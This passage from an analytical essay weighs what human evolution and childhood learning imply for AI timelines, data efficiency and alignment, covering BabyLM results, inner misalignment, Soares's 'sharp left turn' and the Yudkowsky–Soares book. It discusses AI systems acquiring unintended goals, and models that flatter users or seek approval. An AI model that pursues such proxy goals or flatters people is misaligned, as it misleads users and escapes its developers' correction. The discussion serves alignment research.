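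The penalty applies only to luck that engineers would have to repeat. Cotra counted computation from the first neurons onward, and someone rerunning evolution on a computer would not need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. The octopus and the crow suggest that getting from the first simple brains to quite clever animals took little luck. Luck could still matter if early neurons had some rare and valuable property that artificial ones lack, or if the last step to human intelligence was very hard.

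### How much this matters now

The selection effect matters only for estimating how easy intelligence is to find. It doesn't affect the conclusion that AGI is possible, since brains on a single planet are enough for an existence proof.

This bias does not change Cotra's forecast much either. Someone who thought evolution had been extremely lucky could move the evolution anchor's 10% weight to compute requirements above every anchor, which would lower the chance of AI late in the century but barely change the median. The bias matters more for anyone who argues from evolution that AGI must arrive by the time developers can afford 10^41 FLOP.

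Today's AI is better evidence on this question than our own origin, because people would have been here to see the result whether or not large neural networks had turned out to be capable. If useful methods for producing intelligence were so rare that evolution needed a billion planets to find one, it would be surprising that researchers had found a method that produces systems able to write software and prove theorems.

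This evidence is also limited because language models learned from text that people wrote, so they benefit from whatever luck evolution had in producing people. Their success shows that engineers can make a lot of progress without repeating evolution's search, but not that intelligence evolves easily. A sceptic can still suggest that evolution's one very lucky step was some ability that people have and AI does not yet perform well. On the self-sampling view, our having the ability doesn't count against this suggestion, since we would have it however unlikely it was, so the suggestion fails only if AI acquires the ability too.

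## Whether human learning shows that AI could learn from far less data

Humans are still much better than AI at learning from a small amount of data. A learner's sample efficiency is how much it learns from a given amount of data. Many people infer from the human example that methods far more sample-efficient than today's must exist.

The gap is easiest to measure in language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts the speech in a child's surroundings, including what the child overhears, at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30,000 words a day, which comes to about 130 million by the same age. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a language model divides text.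 Taking 100 million words as a round figure for a twelve-year-old, and counting each token as a word, the ratio is

$$\frac{33\times10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 330{,}000$$

A child who heard 7 million words a year would need nearly five million years to hear as much. The other estimates give ratios from 250,000 to 1.4 million. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so counting words instead of tokens would lower all of these ratios by about a quarter.

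The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that because brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 was trained on, there must be network designs with far better scaling laws, the formulas that relate a network's error to the amount of data it has trained on. Pope rejects most arguments from evolution to AI but accepts this one from the brain, because he thinks a brain's learning and a network's training share important causes. His conclusion leaves open who will find such a design and when.

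Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the most fundamental problem with today's models is that they generalise much worse than people. In that interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever thinks the second will probably have the better career, and that today's models resemble the first.

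He regards human learning as "a proof that it can be done" and thinks it points to some principle of machine learning. He said he has opinions about that principle but could not discuss them. He imagines an AI that starts out like a brilliant 15-year-old, knowing little but able to learn any job. He said one possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than people think.

### What evolution may have supplied

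A newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure, unlike an untrained network. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly organised brains. If so, evolution has already done something like a model's training, using the experience of countless ancestors, and counting only the words a child hears leaves out most of the data.

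The genome's 750 megabytes limit how much evolution can have passed on. At roughly four bytes per token, V4-Pro's training text comes to about 130 terabytes, some 180,000 times the size of the genome. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, which even at half a byte each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman defends the comparison between training and evolution but lists this difference in size as a point against it. Genes cannot contain a vocabulary, or more than a tiny part of what a language model stores.

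But a small genome can greatly affect learning. The code that defines and trains a neural network takes up far less than 750 megabytes, and a few lines of it can determine whether the network learns well or badly. Genes could similarly control how synapses change with experience, what a baby pays attention to and what it finds rewarding, though the genome's size also limits how precisely they can specify motives.

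Even if evolution supplied a good learning procedure, human learning still shows that a learner can start from something that fits in a genome and need only 100 million words. The objection matters more for how hard such a starting point is to find. Evolution may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find it, and a short starting point can still be hard to guess, just as a ten-character password can.

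Sutskever accepts that evolution explains much of why people learn to see, hear and move so quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent vision by then, and Sutskever thinks that at five he himself could recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are different because our ancestors did neither until recently. People still learn both reliably, so he concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

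This is good evidence against genes for algebra, but other genes may still help with it indirectly. Mathematics may draw on a much older sense of number and space, and people learn it after years of learning other things. So the argument shows that what evolution supplied is useful far beyond the tasks it was selected for. This is encouraging for engineers, who would rather copy one general method than many special ones, but they still have to find it.

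### Networks trained on a child's share of words

Researchers can test how much of language has to be innate by training a network with no built-in grammar on about as many words as a child hears. They have competed to do this since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants may use 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia, but entrants can assemble their own.

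*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third round drew 32 models. One test, BLiMP, measures how often a model gives the correct sentence the higher probability when two sentences differ in a single point of grammar. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. A network can therefore learn most of the grammar in this test from about as many words as a child hears, which weakens the case that evolution had to supply it.

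The small models did much worse on other tests. They scored below both Llama and people on a set of language-understanding tasks. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

The competition is also easier than a child's task in some ways. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point out that entrants may train a model on the text ten times, for a total of up to a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers defended repetition by saying that people can go back over their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for this in the competition's papers. Much of the text is also unlike what children hear. Transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the training data for the 2024 winner. Even with these advantages,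 the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed generally did worse than people on tests of syntax.

Wilcox (2025), reporting on the first round for the organisers, similarly concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human-scale text but do not yet learn them in a humanlike way. This difference matters a great deal to anyone studying children, but less to whether AI could use less data, since a billion words is still 33,000 times less than V4-Pro's training text.

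Recent progress has been slow. The best new entry in the 100-million-word track in 2025 averaged 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 the organisers got by retraining the previous year's winning design. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assigned the 10-million-word track to an AI system called Qiushi Engine, which read the literature, devised methods and ran the experiments. Its first model scored 42.02 overall. The second scored 42.25 and led the public rankings on 8 September, when the best outside entry had 41.80. The leading models scored only 36 to 41 on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5.

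### Sight, sound and touch

Children also see, hear and touch things, and counting only words ignores all of this. A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a child is awake for 5,000 hours a year, or 72 million seconds by the age of four, and suppose each nerve fibre from the senses carries about one byte a second. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, so the eyes alone send the brain

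$$(2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes per second})\times(7.2\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 1.4\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

The same sum for hearing and touch, with approximate fibre counts, gives smaller totals:

| Sense | Nerve fibres | Bytes by age four | Compared with V4-Pro's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2 million | 1.4 × 10^14 | about the same |
| Touch | 250,000 | 1.8 × 10^13 | a seventh |
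| Hearing | 60,000 | 4 × 10^12 | a thirtieth |

Measured in bytes, there is no data gap between humans and language models. A four-year-old has taken in as much data as one of the largest language models was trained on, and a twelve-year-old has taken in about three times as much.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a child sees usually changes little from one second to the next, while people write text to tell one another things. Children born blind also learn to talk fluently, although on these figures they receive only about a seventh as many bytes as sighted children. So children don't need sight to learn a language from so few words.

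Sight could still make learning easier by showing a child what words refer to. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network to match words with images, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. Given a word for one of 22 common concepts and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a network with no special equipment for language can learn what some words refer to from a small part of one child's experience, though that is a long way from being able to talk.

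*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used similar recordings from 20 families but trained networks only on transcripts of the speech. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, a small version of GPT-2 scored 67% on a simple grammar test, compared with an average of 55% for networks trained on one family's transcripts. Its score on world knowledge stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, no matter how much of the text it was trained on.

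Attempts to supply the missing knowledge through pictures have so far been disappointing. In the BabyLM track for models trained on both images and text, nobody beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 also fell short of them. Those models scored at most 55.8 on language tasks, below the 63.0 of the best text-only model. The organisers supplied the images already processed, which may have limited what models could learn from them. Children may well learn more from what they see than these models do, but their advantage would then again lie in how they learn.

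### Learning after training

The comparison may be fairer if it starts after a model has finished training. Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and that human learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a new task from instructions or examples in its input without changing its parameters. On this view, V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are like our ancestors' experience, and the relevant measure is how much data a trained model needs to learn something new.

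*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on simple video games. It used data from 32 people who had played the games in a brain scanner without being told the rules. The players had to work them out by moving around and seeing what happened, and later levels added new rules. The researchers then gave the games to eight reasoning models as text, identifying objects only by colour, as they had appeared to the people.

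The models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. V4-Pro came closest, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 means that the distribution of these step counts is identical to the human one. Two systems that learned the games from scratch by reinforcement learning scored about 3 because they needed orders of magnitude more experience.

People were still better overall. They solved 75% of the levels they played, while the models solved between 11% and 65%. After a first win, people typically needed 32 more steps to win the same level again, and the models needed 45 to 88. Some of the smaller models kept repeating the route that first worked, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. The conditions also differed, since people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had no such limit and received some general hints about this kind of game.

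A model can learn some new things about as fast as a person can, after reading hundreds of thousands of times as much as any person has. The systems that started from scratch learned slowly, which suggests that much of our speed on a new task comes from knowledge and abilities we already have.

People retain what they learn for longer, however. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) compared people and AI agents playing the same games repeatedly, and found that recent agents designed to learn from experience made noisier and less durable improvements than people did. A person who learns a job on Monday can usually still do it on Friday, but a model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, unless someone saves notes or trains the model further.

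In-context learning also takes a great deal of data to acquire, much more than children need to become quick learners. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM models with prompts alone, instead of training them further for each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times the number of words a child hears by age 12.

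Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured how children speed up. He used parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children could say, at ages from 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow as a power of the child's age *t*, which stands in for how much language the child has heard:

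$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\,\kappa}$$

If κ is 1, hearing a word counts the same at any age, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3. If κ is 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2^11, or about 2,000. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. When he trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ stayed close to 1.

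As the children grow, their memory and hearing of speech improve, and they get better at pronouncing words they already know. These changes account for some of their acceleration without any better learning method. Frank thinks another part comes from learning to learn, as children use the words and grammar they know to work out new ones. Large models do something similar when they learn in context, but ordinary training on as many words as a child gets does not seem to produce this ability.

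### How hard a better method would be to find

People may need less data partly because they do more computation on each piece of it. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 12 years, or 4 × 10^15 for each of the 100 million words the child hears. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters on each token, and training takes about six FLOP for each parameter used, so it uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The brain therefore does about 13,000 times as much computation per word as V4-Pro does per token. V4-Pro trained on about 330,000 times as many words as the child hears, but its training used only about 25 times as much computation in total.

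Much of what the brain does has nothing to do with language, so the figure of 13,000 overstates the difference. But it suggests that a method could learn from less data by doing much more computation on each word. If neurons do more computation than Carlsmith estimated, as Sutskever considers possible, copying the brain's efficiency could require much more computation still. Developers might still find it worthwhile, since they can buy more chips but, as Sutskever points out, the supply of text is finite.

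The human example does show that there is a lot of room for improvement. A physical system that starts from a 750-megabyte genome can learn a language, and later mathematics and programming, from a few years of experience and a tiny fraction of the text that V4-Pro needed. None of the three objections overturns that conclusion, although the first two mean that comparing 100 million words with 33 trillion is too simple.

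Four years of BabyLM have produced useful techniques and small gains, which is some evidence that the better method is hard to find. But the competition keeps computing requirements low so that small teams can take part, and entrants could therefore have missed a method that needs far more computation per word. A larger company may also have made progress it has not published, and outsiders would know little about it, as Sutskever's reticence about his own ideas shows.

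The gap is even less useful for predicting dates, because nothing about children indicates how quickly AI will close it. If sample efficiency tripled every year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for algorithms' compute efficiency, closing a 330,000-fold gap would take between 11 and 12 years. If it grew tenfold every year, closing the gap would take about five and a half years. A single discovery could also close most of it at once.

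AGI might also arrive before AI can learn from as little data as humans do. Every child has to learn to talk from scratch, but a developer can train a model once and copy it millions of times, so the model's inefficient use of data matters less. Low sample efficiency is a more serious handicap in work where little data exists, such as running a particular company or starting a new field of research. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires humanlike learning therefore needs to show that a system trained on almost everything written, and able to learn the rest in context, could not do such work.

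## The view that human evolution warns of AI with unintended goals

Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but few people care how common their genes are. They want food, sex, status, friends and children, and many use contraception. Many alignment researchers conclude that a process that rewards one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, and that AI training could do the same.

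### From an analogy to a prediction

In his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution had not produced creatures that cared only about genetic fitness. Such creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating candy once it reduced their fitness. Part of his answer was that minds able to reason that well about consequences are hard to build.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed the idea into a general account of machine learning. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highest on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, and it may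 find a network that runs an inner search of its own. The goal of that inner search is whatever goal happened to produce good scores during training, not one that a person wrote down.

They imagine an AI that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward in these mazes. If the AI has learned to seek red things and somebody puts it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will navigate skilfully to the furniture. This is inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

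Hubinger and his co-authors used evolution only to illustrate the idea. In their analogy, evolution is the outer process and the brain is the inner one, and a person who decides not to have children may be acting on the brain's goals at the expense of evolution's. In a footnote, they called this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but said they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

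Soares relied on the comparison much more heavily in a 2022 essay, which Jacob Cannell (2023) quotes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have worked out that this spread their genes. Humans can work this out, but they kept the old motives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares predicted that an AI's good behaviour would similarly not survive a large gain in ability, an event he called the sharp left turn.

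Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called "You Don't Get What You Train For", goes further. According to a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

So people have drawn at least three conclusions from human evolution:

- Training *can* give an AI goals other than the one it rewarded.
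- Training is *likely* to do this.
- Nobody can predict what the unintended goals will be.

### How a sweet tooth comes apart from its purpose

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain why selection tends to produce the wrong goals. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so hiding nuts became an instinct. In principle, a squirrel could hide nuts because it wanted descendants and knew that food would run out, but that would take a brain that understands how winter, eating and mating are connected. An instinct could evolve much more easily, and squirrels had to survive many winters before such a brain could have evolved.

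The human sense of taste evolved in a similar way. Genes could link pleasure to sweetness far more easily than to the idea of nutrition. Sweetness therefore became a proxy, something people pursue in place of the real target because the two usually go together.

A proxy can fail even if it doesn't change. Suppose somebody always picks the sweetest food available. The sweetness scores below are invented, and the energy figures are approximate.

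| Food | Sweetness (0 to 10) | Energy (kcal per 100 g) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 20 |
| Berries | 4 | 50 |
| Honey | 8 | 300 |
| Jelly sweetened with sucralose | 9 | 10 |

When only the first three foods exist, this person picks honey, which also has the most energy. Once somebody invents the jelly, the person follows the same rule and picks it, even though it has the least energy.

Sucralose breaks the link between sweetness and energy, and contraception breaks the link between sex and children. Ice cream breaks the link between energy and reproduction. It is high in energy, which helped our ancestors survive and have children, but someone who already has plenty of food may be healthier eating less ice cream.

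People made these inventions because they already wanted sweetness and sex. As they became better at getting what they wanted, they moved further from what selection had favoured. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one when technology brought Oreos and Doritos.

Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar has already happened to chatbots. They argue that models have learned to seek approval, because training does not clearly distinguish between helping users and getting users to say they were helped. As evidence, they cite models flattering people, sometimes to the point of bringing on psychosis. But they also say that training often rewarded flattery. A model that flatters for that reason has learned the goal it was given. The mistake is in the reward, so this is a poor example of inner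 misalignment.

### Whether evolution had a target to miss

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness. He imagines breeding moths for their light colour. He starts with 100 moths and lets all the light ones breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. On average, each copy of the colour gene's light version leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5.

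Those two numbers are the fitness of the two versions. But Sotala was selecting for light moths, and the numbers only measure how strongly he selected for them. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) likewise argues that fitness, under all four of its major definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English cities, and light ones did better again after the air cleared. Some bacteria benefit from producing a toxin and its antidote until every surviving competitor is immune, and then do better without either. On Sotala's account, evolution selected people for a mixture of desires, including desires to have sex, have children and protect them, and people still have all of these. An AI trained consistently towards a single goal should therefore keep that goal even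 more reliably than people have kept theirs.

He also denies that contraception broke a link that had held until recently. Hunter-gatherers have long limited family size, sometimes by infanticide, which one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded in 54 of 141 births. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, because young children are a burden when people move often, while children on a farm grow up to work on it. So people have always weighed having children against other things they want.

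A commenter on Sotala's post gave a good reply to the moth example. A breeder chooses a colour and breeds the moths that have it. In nature, soot and birds determine which moths survive to reproduce, and the common colour is a result of this. The common colour can change, but selection always favours whatever helps moths survive and reproduce. AI training can work in the same way. When a program learns Go by playing against copies of itself, a tactic may stop working once its opponents learn to defend against it, but the reward is always for winning.

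Another weakness in Sotala's optimism about AI is that he names the trait being selected for in hindsight. He can say that evolution selected people to care about their children because we know that they do, but developers have to predict what they are selecting for. If they reward an AI for behaviour that looks caring, they may get an AI that cares or one that is good at appearing to care. Anyone who describes this as training an AI to care about human values is assuming that the training worked.

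In the discussion that followed, Sotala accepted a weaker version of the argument, that a drive keeps producing behaviour when circumstances change, even if the behaviour no longer serves the purpose for which the drive evolved. But he rejected the idea that evolution gives us a strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognisable. Both sides therefore accept that training can produce unintended goals, and this conclusion does not depend on how one describes evolution's target.

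### The case that humans are a success

Cannell argues that humans have been spectacularly successful at what evolution selects for. The United Nations estimates that about 8.3 billion people are alive, as dpa-AFX reported in *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). Cannell considers this more than 10,000 times the success expected of a typical great ape species. He argues that it doesn't matter that people rarely think about spreading their genes, and that a creature that thought about nothing else would probably have done worse.

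He adds that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier dinosaur or elephant civilisations that died out for this reason. But as far as anyone knows, only one lineage on Earth has become intelligent enough to build a civilisation, so we can infer little from the lack of ruins about what usually happens to such species.

One commenter objected that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common *relative* to their rivals, and the two can conflict. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours, but lowers everyone's number of offspring by 20% once the whole population has it. The gene will spread until everyone carries it, and each animal will then leave

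$$1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

times as many offspring as before the gene appeared. If the population had been stable, it will now shrink by 12% each generation. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and between species, which would work against such a gene. The commenter answered that nearly all selection takes place among genes within a species, which is the usual view in biology.

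Whether humans seem successful by population also depends on which species they are compared with. There are about a hundred billion nematodes for every person. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, the blogger tailcalled similarly argues that what evolution seems to have selected for depends on which organisms one counts.

Still, Cannell is right that creatures with no particular interest in genetic fitness have multiplied enormously. This shows that a system with unintended goals can produce the intended result for a very long time. Soares would agree, since he expects the trouble to start only when new options appear. The test of his view in humans is what people did once they could choose how many children to have.

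### What birth rates show

For much of human history, women were able to have five to seven children, which roughly balanced the number who died young, according to *The Global Decline in Human Fertility*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the current figure at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than two-thirds of people now live in countries with birth rates below replacement, the rate that keeps a population stable in the long run, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

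The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably fallen below replacement in 2026, for the first time. They found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 of the 236 countries they examined and levelling off in none, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that replacement for the whole world is estimated at about 2.20 births per woman and that the population is expected to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. On either forecast, the population will keep growing for decades because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children. Cannell's measure therefore reflects past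 birth rates as well as people's choices today.

A low birth rate does not by itself prove that people are leaving fewer descendants than they could. Parents with two children can invest more in each than parents with six. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued that small families may be adaptive for this reason. This would be true only if the better-off children eventually had more children of their own.

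The evidence mostly points the other way. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) used genetic data on 409,629 British people. Combinations of gene variants that predict higher earnings and more education also predicted fewer children in both generations studied, though the pattern reversed among people who became parents late. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of 6,802 women in Chile, found that those in a better social and economic position had fewer children, although they could have supported more. It calls this general pattern an "evolutionary paradox".

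Biologists who study behaviour have mostly assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximise their fitness, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists one explanation, which is that selection never shaped human psychology to choose the best family size, and modern contraception then separated sex from reproduction. Soares says something very similar.

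Cannell expects evolution to correct the problem, because genes that make people want children will spread if other motives fail. They should, but slowly. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites an estimate that genetic differences account for only about 15% of the variation in how many children people have. Suppose women in some country have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child's mother had more children than the average woman, by the variance divided by the mean, which here is one extra child. If 15% of that difference is inherited, the birth rate rises each generation by

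$$0.15 \times \frac{1.5}{1.5} = 0.15\ \text{children per woman.}$$

Fertility would take four generations, or more than a century, to recover from 1.5 to 2.1 children per woman if nothing else changed. People invent new ways to satisfy their desires much faster. The AI equivalent of this recovery would be developers retraining a system whose goals had turned out wrong, which they could do only while they still controlled it.

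### Loving children without loving genes

Most people want children, so evolution seems to have produced at least part of what it selected for. Sotala cites a survey in which 78% of people either had children or wanted them. In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that sperm banks have to pay their donors, although people trying to spread their genes would pay the sperm banks. They add that most tyrants could have had thousands of children and never tried. Soares has also suggested a more extreme test of whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. Somebody who cared only about genetic fitness would agree.

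Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. The child becomes immune to every illness and keeps the same personality. They expect that most parents would eventually want this treatment, which would show that parents care about their children and not their DNA.

The DNA example is weakened by an ambiguity in the word "gene", which can mean a stretch of DNA or, in an older sense that goes back to Gregor Mendel, whatever passes a trait from parents to offspring. Selection favours the spread of inherited traits, whatever carries them. An animal with a hundred spare copies of its DNA in every cell would be no fitter, and human red blood cells discard their DNA. If the new machinery passed the family's traits on to grandchildren, parents who chose it would still be spreading their genes in the older sense, which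 is the one relevant to selection.

This is a good objection to the DNA example, but it does not affect the evidence from sperm banks or contraception. Adoption is also a better example than the imaginary treatment, because adoptive parents already love children who inherited none of their particular traits.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a partial match between an AI's goals and ours would not be much comfort. If an AI cared about human welfare only as people care about genetic fitness, it would serve our welfare until it found something else that satisfied its drives better, as people did with contraception. We would then get only "a pointless shadow" of what we wanted.

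That conclusion depends on which human motive one compares the AI to. An AI that cared about people as little as people care about their genes would be dangerous, but one that cared about us as most parents care about their children might look after us very well. Both motives come from the same evolutionary history, so we cannot use that history to predict which one an AI's concern for people would resemble. That depends on what developers reward and what a network learns from the reward.

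### How likely unintended goals are

The human case is much weaker evidence that AI training is *likely* to produce unintended goals. Nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until modern times, so selection could hardly have made our ancestors want it. They would have ended up with proxies for it whether or not training usually fails to instill goals that the learner can understand. Their example is therefore almost no evidence about how often training fails in that way. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about honesty and kindness before developers train them to be honest and kind.

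People eventually came to understand genetic fitness, but hardly anyone adopted it as a goal. This supports Soares on a narrower point, that a mind with established drives will not adopt its maker's goal just because it finds out what that goal was. Developers who hope that an AI will correct its own goals as it becomes more intelligent should take this seriously. But the human example doesn't show how often training gives a system the wrong drives in the first place.

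Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a model may understand kindness well and still learn to seek approval instead, because being kind and seeking approval would have earned the same reward. That is possible, and it is the same problem as the red doors in the maze. How often it happens depends on how well training separates kindness from approval-seeking, which researchers have to find out by studying AI.

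### Bear fat and ice cream

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how hard it is to predict a proxy by imagining aliens who study human evolution. The aliens might work out that we would like fatty, sweet and salty food. But they might then expect us to eat raw bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, whereas we actually mass-produce ice cream.

A blogger tested this in November 2025 by serving bear fat with honey and salt at a gathering of writers, as *And it was surprisingly good* recounts. The blogger used rendered fat instead of raw to avoid parasites. Six people filled in a survey and rated both the bear fat and ice cream 8.5 out of 10 on average. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both full marks. The tasters had volunteered to try bear fat and were comparing it with their memory of ice cream, so the scores show only that some people like it. Yudkowsky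 replied that it is not a popular treat in supermarkets.

Some commenters thought more careful aliens could have come closer to the right answer, since cows are easier to farm than bears and cream is easier to digest in large amounts than pure fat. Others replied that such explanations are much easier to find in hindsight, and that the aliens would have needed an enormous amount of information about life on Earth.

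The example supports a limited version of the claim that unintended goals are unpredictable. The aliens would have predicted the kind of food correctly, though not the particular food, and a developer who could predict the kind of goal an AI will have would know a lot. Sucralose is the more worrying example because it satisfies the taste for sugar without supplying the energy that made the taste useful. Aliens who correctly predicted that we would love sweet things could still have been wrong about whether those things would nourish us.

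Even if the result of training were completely unpredictable, it would not have to be bad. *IABIED Book Review* defends the book's confidence by comparing it to a lottery, where you cannot predict the winning number but can be nearly certain that your ticket will lose. That works because every number is equally likely and almost all of them lose. Training, by contrast, favours goals that lead to behaviour people rate highly, and some but not all of those goals would be good for us in new situations. The lottery comparison holds only if bad goals are far more likely to emerge, and human evolution is a single case that cannot establish that.

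## The view that people show values can be learned

People may care little about spreading their genes, but most care about their friends and families, and many care about strangers, animals or telling the truth. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think these facts are more useful for AI than facts about contraception. In 2022 they argued that researchers should study how people come to care about things within their lifetimes, because that process already works.

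Their argument is another existence proof. Billions of people have grown up to care about others, despite differences in their genes, cultures and experiences, so some mechanism must produce this even if nobody understands it yet. Turner contrasts this with an old alignment puzzle about how to design an AI that wants the world to contain as many diamonds as possible. Diamonds are easy to define, but the AI might tamper with its own sensors instead of making any, or lose track of its goal when it learned new physics. People had tackled the puzzle by imagining idealised mathematical agents. Turner points out that some people care about real diamonds, so a mind can do this in at least one way, whereas nobody knows whether the imagined designs could work.

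The existence of kind people proves that some minds acquire good values. Anyone who relies on this for AI also needs to show that a teacher can choose which values a mind acquires, and that those values last when the mind becomes far more capable than its teachers. Human lives provide much less evidence for these two claims.

### What genes can specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes cannot directly make people care about each other. His example is the fear of death. A child has to learn what death is, and the idea ends up in a pattern of connections that differs from one brain to the next, so genes cannot contain instructions for finding that pattern and attaching fear to it. Similarly, a programmer would struggle to write code today that could find the idea of a tree in a network that nobody has trained yet.

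Genes can specify circuits that use signals arriving in predictable places. For example, they could specify a circuit that takes input from the eye and responds to cute faces, or one that detects sugar on the tongue. Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple rewards of this kind, along with the brain's methods of learning, and that people learn the rest of their values.

Genes might still be able to target learned ideas by location if everybody's brain stored them in roughly the same place. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the idea of a person would miss it in their brains, so we would expect them to lack whatever concern for others the circuit produces. Turner sees no sign that people born blind lack this concern.

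Turner put the chance that genes have some other way of detecting several such ideas at about 3%, which seems too confident. One way it could happen is seen in newly hatched birds, where a crude inborn preference gets a chick to follow its mother, and the chick then learns to recognise her in detail. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that many inborn circuits work like this, picking out roughly the right thing early in life until what the brain has learned takes over. Another pointed out that genes were regulating hunger and other bodily states long before complicated brains existed, and can guide learning through those states. Both suggestions give genes more influence than Turner allowed, but still leave a great deal to learning.

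### From apple juice to friendship

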